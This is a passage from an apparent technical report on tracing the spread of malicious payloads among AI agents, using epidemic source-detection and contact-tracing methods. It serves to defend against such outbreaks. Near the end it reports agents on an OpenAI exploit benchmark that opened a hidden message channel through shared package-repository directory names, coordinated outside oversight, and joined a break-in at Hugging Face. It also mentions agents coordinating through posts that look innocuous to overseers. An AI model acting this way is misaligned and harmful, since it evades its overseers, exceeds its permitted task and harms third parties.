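There is even less evidence for AI agents. In a press release from Humboldt University of Berlin, Helbing said he hoped the theory would help explain the spread of computer viruses, information and fads, but he reported no test. The review by Zhan and colleagues covers applications to epidemics, online rumours, cyberattacks, biology and supply chains, but not to AI agents. An operator should therefore check the method on simulated outbreaks among their own agents before relying on it. The simulations need a known source and a recorded infection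 time for each agent, so that the operator can see how closely arrival times follow distance from the source.

### Outbreaks without a clear front

Effective distance assumes that one successful contact can carry the payload. If an agent adopts a claim only after hearing it from several others, a single busy edge may not spread it, and the shortest path no longer shows where the claim is going. Under the threshold model with $T = 0.5$, D and E adopt in the same step although their effective distances differ by 0.80. For such payloads, the operator can rank agents by how close each one's share of infected contacts is to its threshold, if earlier cases give some idea of that threshold.

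Stored files can let a lineage start infecting agents again after a long pause, as in the *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulations. These late arrivals fall far from any line fitted to the earlier ones. The operator should therefore count every infected file as part of the wavefront for as long as a clean agent can open it, even if the agent that wrote it has been shut down.

Contact shares are an unreliable guide to spread by broadcast. A traveller can take only one flight at a time, so a city that sends people to many destinations sends fewer to each, whereas every reader of a post receives the whole post. If 50 agents read A's only post, each accounts for 2 per cent of A's contacts and has an effective distance of 4.91, further than any agent in the example. Yet all 50 could be infected within minutes, and the order in which they adopt may reflect only when each one next checks the board. To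 forecast this spread, an operator needs the reading schedule and the chance that one reading infects an agent.

If an outbreak starts in several places, the fronts overlap. Najem, Klushin and Touma (2025), in *Networked Infectiousness*, simulated an epidemic across roughly 1,550 localities in Lebanon and placed the first infections according to each locality's prominence in the traffic network. Circular fronts appeared only around day 280, when the front was at an effective distance of 10.96, close to the maximum of about 11.4. Software based on Brockmann and Helbing's method identified Beirut, the most populous and best-connected locality, as the single source. Beirut was a reasonable summary of where the infection was concentrated, but an investigator looking for every starting point would have missed the others. A similar mistake with agents would be to blame a busy coordinator when several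 agents had separately read the same infected web page.

### Running effective distance backwards

If the logs show which infected file or message each agent read before adopting the payload, an investigator can follow those links back to the source. When some of the links are missing, the investigator can use source detection, which involves assessing how well each possible source accounts for the known infections.

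Suppose another department runs A and B. It shares their message counts but doesn't let the operator inspect their files, so the operator can't tell whether or when they were infected. The operator's own records show that C was infected at 10:00, D at 10:20, E at 11:00 and F at 11:15. If the outbreak had a single source within the network, that source must be A, B or C, because D, E and F have no path to C.

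| Candidate | Distance to C | Distance to D | Distance to E | Distance to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.61 | 2.92 | 3.71 | 3.92 |
| B | 1.69 | 1.69 | 2.80 | 2.69 |
| C | 0 | 3.30 | 1.11 | 2.11 |

Spread from A would produce the observed order. Spread from B would infect C and D together and F before E, while spread from C would reach D last. The correlation between distance from the candidate source and arrival time is 0.998 for A, 0.94 for B and 0.26 for C.

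These values are fragile, however, because they are based on only four arrivals. If F had been infected at 11:00 and E at 11:15, the correlation would be 0.95 for A and 0.97 for B, so B would rank first. An operator who dated infections from nightly copies of memory files could easily get two arrivals in the wrong order.

If the operator knows which agents are infected but not when they were infected, Brockmann and Helbing's approach is to look for a candidate source whose distances to the infected agents are both short and similar. The distances to C, D, E and F average 3.29 from A, with a standard deviation of 0.54, and 2.22 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.53. B now looks better than A by both measures, so the arrival times were the only reason to prefer A.

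Brockmann and Helbing also traced past outbreaks of SARS, H1N1 and the bacterium EHEC. According to Zhan and colleagues, the method sometimes found the origin, but in other cases the answer depended on the period of data used. An operator can check for this by repeating the calculation without the earliest arrival, and then without the latest.

### Rumour centrality and the Jordan centre

Two older methods use only the contact graph and a list of infected agents. Rumour centrality counts the orders in which an infection starting at each candidate could have reached all the others. On a tree, which is a graph without loops, the count for candidate $v$ is

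$$R(v) = \frac{n!}{\prod_u n_u^{(v)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of infected agents and $n_u^{(v)}$ is the number of infected agents in the branch that starts at $u$ when $v$ is the root.

For example, five adjacent agents might be infected in a long line in which every agent reads both of its neighbours. If the source is at one end of the infected stretch, the infections can have happened in only one order. If it is in the middle, there are $5!/(5\times2\times1\times2\times1) = 6$ possible orders. From left to right, the counts for the five agents are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, which add up to 16. If every agent was equally likely to be the source beforehand and infection passes along every edge at the same rate, dividing an agent's count by 16 gives the probability that it is the source. The middle agent is the most likely source, but its probability is only 37.5 per cent.

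According to Zhan and colleagues, these counts give the most likely source only if there is a single source, no node recovers, the network is an infinite tree in which every node has the same number of neighbours, and transmission times follow the same exponential distribution on every edge. Agent networks usually contain loops, and some edges are much busier than others, so the possible orders are hard to count and not equally likely.

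The Jordan centre is the candidate whose greatest distance to any known infected agent is smallest. Finding it takes less information, since only some of the infected agents need to be known. In the example, C, D, E and F are at most three hops from A and at most two from B or C, so B and C tie and A comes last. If A was the source, the method misses it because it favours agents nearer the middle of the infected group.

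The same weakness appears with real rumours. Zhan and colleagues describe work on social-media rumours about COVID-19 and the 2020 American election, in which the account that started a rumour could be far from the centre of its spread. An agent that passes a payload to one other agent and then sends nothing more will probably also be at the edge of the graph.

### Likelihood methods

A likelihood method calculates, for each candidate source, how probable the observed records would be if the outbreak had started there. For six agents, an investigator can do the calculation by hand. This example again assumes that every message has the same chance of infecting its reader, and it uses only the order of infection, which was C, D, E, F.

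If B was the source, C and D each read five of its messages, so C is infected first with probability 5/10. D then reads six messages from infected agents for every nine that E reads, so D is next with probability 6/15. After that, nine messages go to E for every ten that go to F, so E is next with probability 9/19. The probability of the whole order is

$$\frac{5}{10}\times\frac{6}{15}\times\frac{9}{19} \approx 0.095.$$

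Nobody observed when B was infected, so for source A the investigator must add up the probabilities over all the possible times, which gives a likelihood of 0.111. The total for source C is 0.047. The likelihoods for A, B and C are in the ratio 7:6:3. If the candidates were equally likely beforehand, A has a probability of 44 per cent, B 37.5 per cent and C 19 per cent.

This is a much weaker case for A than the correlation of 0.998 suggested. Swapping E and F in the order doesn't change the ratio. E reads only C, and F reads only D and E, so once C and D are infected, later infections don't depend on where the outbreak began. The effective distance method used the last two arrivals as evidence about the source, but under this model they provide none.

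Larger networks have too many possible histories to add up exactly, so investigators approximate. Dynamic message passing starts from each candidate source and calculates every agent's probability of infection by a given time. It then multiplies the probabilities of the observed states. This product is only an approximate likelihood because it treats the agents as independent, which they are not. Belief propagation, which also appeared in the section on edge weights, includes the observations from the start and calculates which histories fit them.

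The investigator can also simulate many outbreaks from each candidate source and count how often the result resembles the real outbreak. Exact matches are rare in a large network, so the investigator has to decide how close a match must be. Comparing which agents were infected may favour a different source from comparing when they were infected. Running more simulations reduces random error but doesn't correct for a wrong infection rate.

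| Method | What it needs to know about infections | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour centrality | Every infected agent at one time | A contact graph without loops, and equal infection rates |
| Jordan centre | Some of the infected agents | The contact graph |
| Effective distance | Arrival times, or a list of infected agents | The share of each writer's contacts that goes to each reader |
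| Likelihood | Any mix of infected, clean and dated agents | Infection and recovery rates, and how the records came to be incomplete |

Likelihood methods can also use clean agents as evidence. If A were the source and sent B hundreds of messages, B would probably be infected, so finding B clean would count against A. The investigator must distinguish agents found clean from agents nobody checked. If the software treats both as clean, it will wrongly count missing records as evidence against nearby candidate sources.

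Timing matters for all these methods. In one set of simulations that Zhan and colleagues describe, accuracy generally fell as a larger share of the network became infected. That result is limited to the models tested, but operators should in any case copy memory files and logs as soon as they discover an outbreak, before agents overwrite them.

### When different sources leave the same records

Sometimes no method can identify the source, because two candidates would have produced the same records. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, three nodes form a line and transmission along each edge takes exactly one hour. If the investigator knows only that the middle node was infected one hour after the outbreak began, either end could be the source. A record of which end was infected at the start would identify it.

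The six-agent network is close to a case like this. Only the two messages that C read directly from A distinguish A from B as possible sources. Without them, anything that started at A would have to pass through B, and A's effective distances to C, D, E and F would each be exactly 1 more than B's. Starting at A instead of B would then delay all four arrivals by the same amount, so the gaps between them would not change. Unless the investigator knew when the outbreak began, they could not tell from those arrivals whether it started at A or B.

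Some methods test a candidate source by subtracting the expected travel time from each arrival time to get an implied start time. For the true source, these start times should nearly agree. If travel times from candidate A are all longer than those from candidate B by the same amount, the start times agree equally well for both, but are earlier for A.

If the logs include the two messages, how often each order occurs depends on whether A or B is the source. An investigator who observed many separate outbreaks from the same source could therefore eventually identify it, although a single outbreak may still fit both. Zhan and colleagues point out that repeated observations of one outbreak are not independent outbreaks. Checking the same agents every hour would therefore not replace observing more outbreaks, although it might help to date the infections.

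The number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of sources. Among 1,000 agents there are 1,000 possible single sources but 499,500 possible pairs. A program that assumes one source will still return a best candidate when there were two, so a poor fit for every candidate is a reason to consider several sources or contacts missing from the data.

### Reporting candidates with probabilities

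An investigator should therefore report a set of candidates with a probability for each, instead of a single name. In the example, A and B have a combined probability of 81 per cent, so a set meant to include the true source at least 80 per cent of the time contains both. A 90 per cent set must also include C. Reporting only A would be wrong more often than right, and an operator might then clean A and leave a payload in place at B.

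The report should also state how probable the investigator considered each candidate before looking at the spread. Suppose A regularly read outside web pages and the other candidates did not, so the investigator considered A three times as likely as either of them to have introduced the payload. Multiplying A's likelihood by three changes the ratio to 21:6:3, or 70, 20 and 10 per cent. This is reasonable if the information about web access came from somewhere other than the outbreak. Raising A's starting probability because the contact data implicated A would count the same evidence twice.

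A candidate set also helps the operator choose what to inspect next. A reads no other agent, so if the outbreak had one source, finding the payload in A's files would identify A as the source. B reads only A, so finding the payload only in B's files would rule out C but would not show whether the outbreak started at A or B. The other department could therefore learn more about the source by inspecting A once than the operator could by examining E and F again. If A has since restarted from a clean copy, its current files are no use and the operator needs an older backup.

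The probabilities need testing. The operator can simulate outbreaks with known sources, hide the same kinds of records that are missing from the real logs, and count how often a 90 per cent set contains the source, which should be about nine times in ten. The sets must also be small enough to be useful, since a set that lists every agent always contains the source. Zhan and colleagues describe a study of cholera in KwaZulu-Natal in which both coverage and set size were checked on simulated outbreaks. The results for the real epidemic of 2000 to 2002 could not be checked, because nobody knows independently where the disease entered.

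Finally, the set should allow for a source outside the graph. A method that ranks only recorded agents will always choose one of them, even if the payload came from an unlogged agent. Investigators of computer intrusions face the same problem, because the first suspicious event recorded on a machine may have been triggered from another machine, or earlier events may predate the logs. If C's first contact with the payload might predate the logs, the investigator should add "unrecorded source" to the set and assign it a probability, even if only a rough estimate.

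## What missing contact data hides, and how much can be recovered

Incomplete logs can hide where an outbreak began, make one outbreak look like several, lower its apparent reproduction number, and change which agents seem likely to be affected next. The size of these errors depends on coverage (the share of agents or contacts that the logs record) and on whether the gaps are random.

### Which gaps are random

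| Gap | Typical cause | Random? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents outside the organisation | A supplier or customer runs them | No, whole teams are missing together |
| Unlogged channels | Agents read files through the shell | No, every contact on the channel is missing |
| Late or wrong time stamps | A slow clock or a delayed upload | Rarely, since one clock affects all of a machine's records |
| Sampled logs | The operator keeps a fixed share to save storage | Yes for messages, but not for edges |
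| Falsified records | An agent or intruder edits the log | No |

Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of shared control over interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, so it could in principle log them all. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on common rules, but none controls the whole system. In open environments, there is no common authority, and an organisation may be unable to see what happens outside its own systems.

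Sampling messages can hide rarely used edges much more often than busy ones. If an operator keeps a random 10 per cent of messages, an edge with $n$ messages stays visible with probability $1-0.9^n$. In the six-agent network, that probability is 65 per cent for the ten messages from D to F but only 10 per cent for the single message from C to D. A rarely used link between two teams is therefore easy to miss, even if it is the payload's only route between them.

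Wrong time stamps can make a real contact look impossible. Suppose B writes a message at 10:40 and D reads it at 10:45, but D's clock is 35 minutes slow. The log shows D reading the message at 10:10, so an investigator who accepts only time-respecting paths would discard the contact. But D can't have read the message before B wrote it, so D's clock must be at least 30 minutes slow. If D then writes to F at a logged time of 10:20 and F reads the message at 11:00, D's clock can be at most 40 minutes slow, because D must have written the message before F read it. If B's and F's clocks agree, the investigator can move all of D's records forward by 30 to 40 minutes.

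Falsified records can add contacts as well as remove them. Zhan and colleagues recommend testing source-detection methods separately against missing edges, false edges and missing nodes, because each changes the possible paths differently. They also recommend stating whether gaps depend on how well connected a node is or on whether it is infected. Schroeder de Witt warns that agents could coordinate through posts that look innocuous to an overseer, so even a complete and accurate log may not expose the coordination.

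### What random gaps remove

Suppose each agent keeps logs with probability $c$, independently of the others. If a contact is visible only when both agents log it, the visible share of edges is $c^2$. If a record from either agent is enough, the share is

$$1-(1-c)^2.$$

At 70 per cent coverage, the share is 49 per cent if both logs are needed and 91 per cent if either one is enough. The 91 per cent figure is somewhat optimistic, because a writer's log shows that it sent a message but not that anyone read it. If the reader's log is required and is enough on its own, the share equals the coverage, $c$.

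| A contact is visible if | Edges, $c = 0.5$ | Edges, $c = 0.7$ | Edges, $c = 0.9$ | Whole three-hop chain, $c = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents log | 25% | 49% | 81% | 24% |
| The reader logs | 50% | 70% | 90% | 34% |
| Either agent logs | 75% | 91% | 99% | 78% |

A chain of three hops involves four agents. If each agent independently has a 70 per cent chance of logging, and all four must log for the whole chain to be visible, the chance of seeing the whole chain is $0.7^4$, or 24 per cent.

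These losses break up transmission trees. In a tree, the number of separate pieces equals the number of nodes minus the number of edges. If one source leads to $N$ infected agents in total and both ends must log, the expected number of visible pieces is

$$cN-c^2(N-1).$$

With 100 infected agents and 70 per cent coverage, the investigator sees about 70 cases, split into 21 or 22 pieces. Each piece has its own apparent source, so the investigator could easily mistake a single outbreak for about 20 independent ones, or for a coincidence.

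Missing links also lower the estimated reproduction number, R. If the logs capture each transmission with probability 0.6, a true R of 1.66 looks like about 1.0. The operator would think the outbreak was holding steady when each generation of infections was about two-thirds larger than the last.

The growth rate can help because it can be measured without knowing who infected whom. If the logs capture a constant share of cases, the visible count doubles as fast as the true one. In the simple model from the first section, with growth rate $r$ and recovery rate $\mu$, the reproduction number is $1+r/\mu$. If the count doubles every seven hours, $r$ is about 0.1 per hour, so with $\mu = 0.2$ the estimate is 1.5 whatever that share is. But operators tend to switch on more logging once they discover an outbreak. If the share of visible cases rose from 30 to 60 per cent over those seven hours,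 the visible count would quadruple and the estimate would be 2.0.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that agents mix at random. *Inferring R0 in emerging epidemics* (2016) tested this by simulating 1,000 outbreaks, with parameters close to Ebola's, on a network of physicists linked by joint papers. Half of the growth-based estimates that assumed random mixing were between 12 and 45 per cent higher than estimates based on who infected whom. If the true value were 1.5, those estimates would be between about 1.7 and 2.2.

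At low coverage, the logged contact graph breaks into fragments. In a random graph, where every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked, a logged agent has on average $ck$ logged contacts, with $c$ the coverage and $k$ the mean number of contacts per agent. If $ck$ is below 1, all the fragments are small, and a search that follows visible links soon runs out of agents. With an average of three contacts per agent, the largest connected group contains about 82 per cent of logged agents at 70 per cent coverage and 31 per cent at 40 per cent coverage. At 30 per cent coverage, no large group remains. A network built around a busy coordinator or message board can stay connected at lower coverage, but only if the logs include that hub.

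### Hiding one agent in the example network

Suppose B belongs to another organisation and the logs omit every message it wrote or read. This removes 18 of the 50 messages in the six-agent network. Because effective distance uses shares of the visible contacts, A now seems to send everything to C.

| Agent | Effective distance from A, all agents logged | Effective distance from A, B hidden |
|---|---|---|
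| C | 2.61 | 1.00 |
| D | 2.92 | 4.30 |
| E | 3.71 | 2.11 |
| F | 3.92 | 3.11 |

The predicted order changes from C, D, E, F to C, E, F, D. D drops to last because the only visible route to it is now the single message from C. In the earlier calculation, the payload reached D before E and F on average, so an operator who inspected agents in the new order would reach D too late.

Missing data also makes the wavefront look smaller than it is. When A and B are both infected, the wavefront contains 12 messages, but the operator sees only the two from A to C. If each message has a 20 per cent chance of infecting its reader, C's risk appears to be 36 per cent when it is actually 79 per cent. D's true risk is 67 per cent, but D does not appear on the observed wavefront.

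Once C and D are both infected, C appears from the logs to have infected D. If C was infected before it wrote to D and the six messages D read arrived in random order, the probability that C's message infected D is only 1/6. Cutting the edge from C to D would therefore leave the more likely route open.

### Evidence from networks with missing nodes

Génois, Vestergaard and colleagues (2015) measured these effects in *Compensating for population sampling in simulations of epidemic spread*. They used data from wearable sensors that recorded face-to-face contacts every 20 seconds in an office, a high school and a scientific conference. They removed a random share of people from the data and simulated epidemics among those who remained. As they removed more people, large outbreaks became rarer and eventually disappeared. Removing a person has the same effect as making them immune, because the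 simulated infection cannot pass through them.

Several other statistics barely changed. If a share $f$ of people is missing, the density of links stays the same because the numbers of actual and possible links fall by the same factor, although the average number of contacts falls to $1-f$ of its true value. The distributions of contact durations and of contacts per link also stayed the same. The visible part of a network could therefore look normal to an operator who is greatly underestimating how far a payload could spread.

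*How to estimate epidemic risk from incomplete contact diaries data?* (2016) found the same bias when the gaps came from data collection. Matching sensor records to students' contact diaries left 108 students in six classes. Simulations on this reduced network strongly underestimated the epidemic risk found with the full sensor network.

A hidden agent can also infect agents that the operator can see. In *Phantom cascades*, Belák, Mashhadi and colleagues (2015) call a visible node "phantomly activated" if the path that led to it included at least one hidden node. They hid between 10 and 50 per cent of nodes in five networks, simulated independent cascades with and without the hidden nodes, and counted only the visible nodes each cascade reached. In the worst case, the simulations without hidden nodes missed about 80 per cent of the visible nodes reached in the full network. The errors were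 nearly always underestimates, and they grew when the cascade started from fewer nodes. They were small in a purely random graph, where cascades were short.

The worst case was a network of 16,619 nodes with half of them hidden and a single starting node, which resembles the start of an agent outbreak. The forecast from the visible network never reached 100 nodes, but the actual cascade passed 100.

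### Evidence from digital contact tracing

COVID-19 phone apps were a large test of tracing with partial coverage, because they could record a contact only if both people used them. *COVID-19 Digital Contact Tracing Applications and Techniques* (2021) calculates that with 25 per cent uptake, roughly Singapore's level at the time, both people would have the app in only 6.25 per cent of random pairs. Modelling studies reviewed in *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (2021) found that uptake mattered more than any other factor in reducing the reproduction number. Many governments aimed for 60 to 80 per cent uptake and fell short, but Qatar reached 85 to 95 per cent by making its app mandatory.

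A contact-tracing app can be accurate within the group it covers and still miss most contacts because that group is small. In *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) analysed contacts among 12.5 per cent of Norwegian adults and measured the technology's tracing efficacy at 80 per cent. If people mix at random, both people would have the app in only 1.6 per cent of pairs, and it would detect about 1.3 per cent of all contacts. Still, at least 11 per cent of the close contacts it found were ones manual tracers could not have identified.

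Contact data can also go unused or arrive too late. *Characterising the role of human behaviour in the effectiveness of contact-tracing applications* (2023) describes an outbreak of 619 cases in New South Wales in which only 32 people used the app to warn a contact. Manual tracers found 25,300 close contacts, and the app found 17 that they had missed. Most people whom the app warned had already heard from a tracer, because the app's procedure was slow. Agent logs could be delayed in the same way if investigators have to request them from several teams and wait days for an answer.

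The NHS app in England and Wales did better. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 23 per cent of the population used the app once numbers had settled. Between 71 and 88 per cent of users had contact tracing switched on, and an estimated 40 to 55 per cent of those who tested positive agreed to notify their contacts. At these rates, if people mixed at random, the app could act on only about 1 to 2 per cent of contacts. Kendall and colleagues still estimate that it prevented about a million cases in its first year (range 450,000 to 1.4 million).

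That estimate comes from a model with uncertain assumptions about how people responded, but it isn't implausible. App users probably met one another more often than random mixing implies, and preventing one infection also prevents those it would have led to. People who had just received a notification were at least twice as likely to test positive as a random person over 16, and 26 times as likely at the peak. Partial contact data can therefore be good enough to decide whom to warn, even when it is much too sparse to reconstruct the outbreak.

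### Why fixed gaps are worse than scattered ones

Two logging systems can reveal the same share of contacts and still differ in what they find. Mancastroppa, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic sampling effects favor manual over digital contact tracing*, compared app-based tracing with interviews in which people recall a random share of their contacts. An app used by a share $f$ of people covers $f^2$ of contacts, so they set the chance of recalling each contact in an interview to $f^2$ as well. The interviews still controlled the simulated epidemic better.

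Their explanation applies directly to agents. Suppose an infected agent infects $n$ others and an investigator tries to trace it from any of them. If the logs hold a random share $f^2$ of contacts, the chance of finding the infector is

$$1-(1-f^2)^n.$$

If instead a fixed share $f$ of agents log everything and the rest log nothing, the chance is

$$f\,\big(1-(1-f)^n\big).$$

With $f = 0.7$, both formulas give 49 per cent for one victim. For two victims, the first gives 74 per cent and the second 64 per cent. For ten, they give 99.9 and 70 per cent. The second result is lower because an infector that never logs stays invisible however many agents it infects.

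The people with the most contacts may also be the least likely to take part in contact tracing. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions* describes a German survey in which 91 per cent of people with frequent contacts were able to use the official app but only 31 per cent were willing to use it correctly. An operator who keeps only some of the busiest agents' logs to save storage creates a similar problem.

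### Recording more of the contacts

The best remedy is to close the gaps before an outbreak. If every agent records what it reads and who wrote it, a writer that keeps no logs still appears in its readers' records. In the example, reader logs would restore the ten messages that C and D read from B, but the eight that B read from A would still be missing. B would then appear to have read no messages, and unless the investigator marks its reading history as unknown, a source-detection program might choose B as the source only because B's logs are missing.

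If each message carries an identifier that both sides store, organisations with separate logs can match them to confirm a contact without exchanging the message's content. Under federated governance, the shared rules could require both sides to store such an identifier. In open environments, an outside agent may use several names, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the infrastructure that controls depend on but that still has gaps. Wang and colleagues found that existing systems integrate provenance across agents only to a limited extent, and that none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests a complete chain of evidence.

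Logs must also go back far enough to show which agent infected the first known case. Bradshaw, Alley and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control*, modelled an epidemic with a starting reproduction number of 2.5. Tracing forward from known cases, using contacts going back two days before symptoms, lowered the reproduction number by up to 0.24. Tracing backward as well, to find the infector and then the infector's other contacts, roughly doubled the reduction. Extending the window to six days lowered the reproduction number by up to another 0.42, because many people had met their infector more than two days before their symptoms began. The right window for agents depends on how long they carry a payload before anybody notices. If that is often a week, logs deleted after two days usually won't include the infecting contact.

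### Where to put a limited number of monitors

If logging every agent is impractical, an operator can log a few completely, called sentinel agents. They may be existing agents or new ones the operator places on a channel to watch for a payload. A new sentinel on a message board can show that a payload is circulating there, but not which other agents have read it.

The best agent to monitor depends on whether the operator wants to detect outbreaks or trace their source. In the six-agent network, suppose the operator can monitor one agent, any agent is equally likely to be the source, and an outbreak eventually infects every agent it can reach. Monitoring F would detect every outbreak, because every other agent has a path to F. For the same reason, an infection at F would provide no evidence about the source. C is infected only if the outbreak began at A, B or C, so monitoring C would halve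 the number of possible sources, but it would miss outbreaks that began at D, E or F.

Zhan and colleagues describe a general rule for choosing up to $K$ monitors when the aim is to find the source. The operator selects the set $V$ that maximises

$$I(S;Q_V) = H(S)-H(S\mid Q_V),$$

where $S$ is the unknown source, $Q_V$ is what the monitors record, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The result is the average reduction in uncertainty about the source. Measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, a monitor at C provides 1 bit and a monitor at B, D or E about 0.92. A monitor at A provides 0.65, and one at F provides none. These values count only whether the monitored agent becomes infected. Arrival times from two or more monitors could separate the sources further.

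When the aim is early warning, the usual measure is the average delay before the first alarm. This average can mislead because it leaves out outbreaks that never triggered an alarm. A monitor that detects a third of outbreaks in ten minutes and misses the rest would have a better average than one that detects them all in an hour. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of outbreaks detected.

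All these calculations require a map of the network. Without one, the operator can still find busy writers by choosing an agent at random and then monitoring one of the agents it reads. Suppose a network has 100 agents, and 99 of them read only the remaining one, a coordinator. Choosing an agent at random finds the coordinator 1 per cent of the time, while choosing an agent and then one of its writers finds the coordinator 99 per cent of the time. This works because an individual with many contacts can be reached through any of them, which is also why interviews found very active spreaders in the study by Mancastroppa and colleagues. The operator needs only the reader's log, provided it identifies the writer.

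### Inferring hidden edges and unseen contacts

Investigators who can no longer record more data can sometimes infer missing edges from repeated cascades. *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (2010) considers a network in which we know when each node adopted each of many ideas but not who passed them on. It looks for the set of edges that makes the observed adoption times most probable.

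Suppose D takes up a new habit within an hour of A in seven out of ten cases, although the logs show no path that could explain it. If D had a 20 per cent chance of taking up any given habit in that hour anyway, seven or more matches would occur by chance in only about one in 1,200 sets of ten cases. A single match would occur by chance one time in five, which is why the method needs many cascades. The method would probably add an edge from A to D, even though the habits passed through B. That edge would improve forecasts for D, but blocking contact between A and D would not stop the spread, because the two were never in direct contact.

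The method assumes that the network stays the same from one cascade to the next, but in the experiments by Destefanis and Aste, two batches with the same configuration produced very different amounts of messaging. It could also add a false edge between agents that behave alike only because they share a model or a prompt.

Another option is to allow for unseen contacts in the calculation. With B hidden, D has one visible message from an infected agent, namely C. If D also read $m$ unseen messages from infected agents, and each message was equally likely to be the one that infected it, the probability that C's message did so is

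$$\frac{1}{1+m}.$$

This is 100 per cent if the software assumes nothing is missing, 50 per cent if it assumes one unseen message and 17 per cent if it assumes five. The outbreak data alone usually cannot determine $m$. A separate count might, for example if a gateway shows that D received six messages while the detailed logs contain only one.

Génois and colleagues estimated how far an infection could spread without knowing the missing contacts. They measured the density of links within and between groups in the recorded data, along with the number and timing of contacts per link. They then added the missing people back with invented contacts that had the same statistics, and simulated epidemics on the result. These estimates were much closer to the truth than those from the incomplete data. Matching only the average density of links produced large overestimates. Even the best version overestimated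 the largest outbreaks, because the invented links did not reproduce small circles of friends or colleagues.

Belák and colleagues tested two simpler corrections for the size of a simulated cascade. The first divides the result by the visible share of nodes. The second also lets the hidden nodes added by this scaling infect others. Suppose half the agents are hidden and a simulation on the visible network infects four agents in each of two rounds. The first correction doubles the total from 8 to 16, or 8 per round. The second adds four hidden agents in round one, and if each infects one visible agent on average, the second-round total becomes 12 instead of 8, and the overall total becomes 20. The second correction was usually more accurate in their tests, but both require knowing the share of hidden nodes and were tested only with nodes hidden at random.

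An operator who has inspected the logged agents and counted the infected ones needs only the first correction, because that count already includes visible agents infected through hidden ones. A simulation on the visible network leaves those agents out.

### Measuring coverage and reporting a range

Nearly every correction depends on knowing how much contact data is missing. An operator can measure this by sending harmless test messages between agents and counting how many appear in the logs. If 72 out of 100 appear, the logs probably record between 62 and 80 per cent of the contacts on those channels.

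Two independent records of the same contacts provide another estimate of the total number of contacts. If a gateway recorded 80 contacts, the agents' own logs recorded 60, and 48 appear in both, the estimated total is $80\times60/48 = 100$. Together the two records contain 92 contacts, so about eight are missing from both. The estimate will be too low if some contacts use a channel that neither system can record, and test messages won't reveal a channel the operator doesn't know about.

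The operator can then include this uncertainty in the result. Génois and colleagues suggest running the reconstruction with the lowest and highest plausible shares of missing people, and reporting both results. The same approach works for the reproduction number, R. If contact coverage is between 62 and 80 per cent, an apparent R of 1.0 corresponds to a true value between 1.25 and 1.6, so the outbreak is growing. An apparent R of 0.7 corresponds to a true value between 0.88 and 1.13, so the operator cannot tell whether the outbreak is growing or shrinking.

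These ranges assume that the missing contacts resemble the recorded ones, and they are much wider without that assumption. Suppose an operator has logs for 70 of 100 agents and finds 14 of the 70 infected. If infection is equally common among the other 30, there are 20 infected agents in total. If nothing is known about the other 30, the total could be anywhere from 14 to 44. The wider range is more appropriate when the unlogged agents all belong to one outside team, because they may be infected at a different rate.

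### Losses that no calculation can reverse

Zhan and colleagues point out that processing a fixed set of records cannot increase the information it contains about the source. A better algorithm may use the records more fully, and outside evidence may add to them, but neither restores what the logging system discarded. For example, if no log contains B's messages, no analysis of the remaining logs can show whether B or another unlogged agent infected D, though an old backup of D's context might.

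The reconstruction by Génois and colleagues fails when a whole department is missing or its remaining members have no recorded contacts with anyone. It also needs an estimate of how many people are missing, because adding an arbitrary number can produce an epidemic of any size. An operator whose agents exchange files with an unknown number of outside agents lacks this estimate, so it can report how far a payload has spread among the logged agents but not in total.

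Even a well-resourced investigation leaves some cases unexplained. In late 2020, when Norway could test everyone with symptoms or a suspected exposure, the source of infection was unknown or missing for 20 per cent of reported cases, according to *The First GAEN-Based COVID-19 Contact Tracing App in Norway* (2021). If an investigation of AI agents traces every infection to a logged contact, it has probably misidentified some of the sources.

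## A real case: the OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a shared message board, and about 700 of those took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises reconstructing the events for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report and OpenAI's own technical report were both published on 26 August.

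### A graph that was meant to have no edges

The intended graph had tens of thousands of nodes and no edges. But the agents could all install software from Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted, and Artifactory did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents discovered that they could create directories there whose names other agents could read. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, decided that its task was impossible and used a directory name to ask for help, which became the first message on the main board.

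If the board is treated as a node, the observed graph links the 1,200 agents through at most 2,400 edges. Those edges don't show which messages changed what an agent did, so Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the agents' transcripts in sections and pick out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read in each section. Matching the two lists gave a database of about 110,000 messages, although the board held only a little over 70,000 messages and files. The surplus is probably mostly messages that agents tried to post but couldn't. An investigator who assumed that other agents had read all of these would record contacts that never happened.

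Raw entry counts are even less accurate. Agents split each file into about 180 pieces on average, so the board's messages and files took up 1.2 million entries. If an investigator used entries as the message count $n$ in an edge weight, an average file would count as much as about 180 messages.

The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" on the board referred to a phase of a project, and later realised that it was part of two agents' names. They were also unsure whether each name always belonged to the same agent until they had enough transcripts to trace messages to their writers.

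### Joining the board and joining the attack

An agent could use the board without attacking anybody, so using the board and taking part in the attack need separate criteria. OpenAI found 1,196 transcripts by searching for the board's address. This search measures exposure, because it also matches agents that only read the board. To identify the attack, Wijk and colleagues used a language model as a classifier. It counted both direct attacks on Hugging Face and preparatory steps, such as searching the internet for leaked credentials, so the figure of 700 includes agents that never entered Hugging Face's systems.

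| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | First message on the main board |
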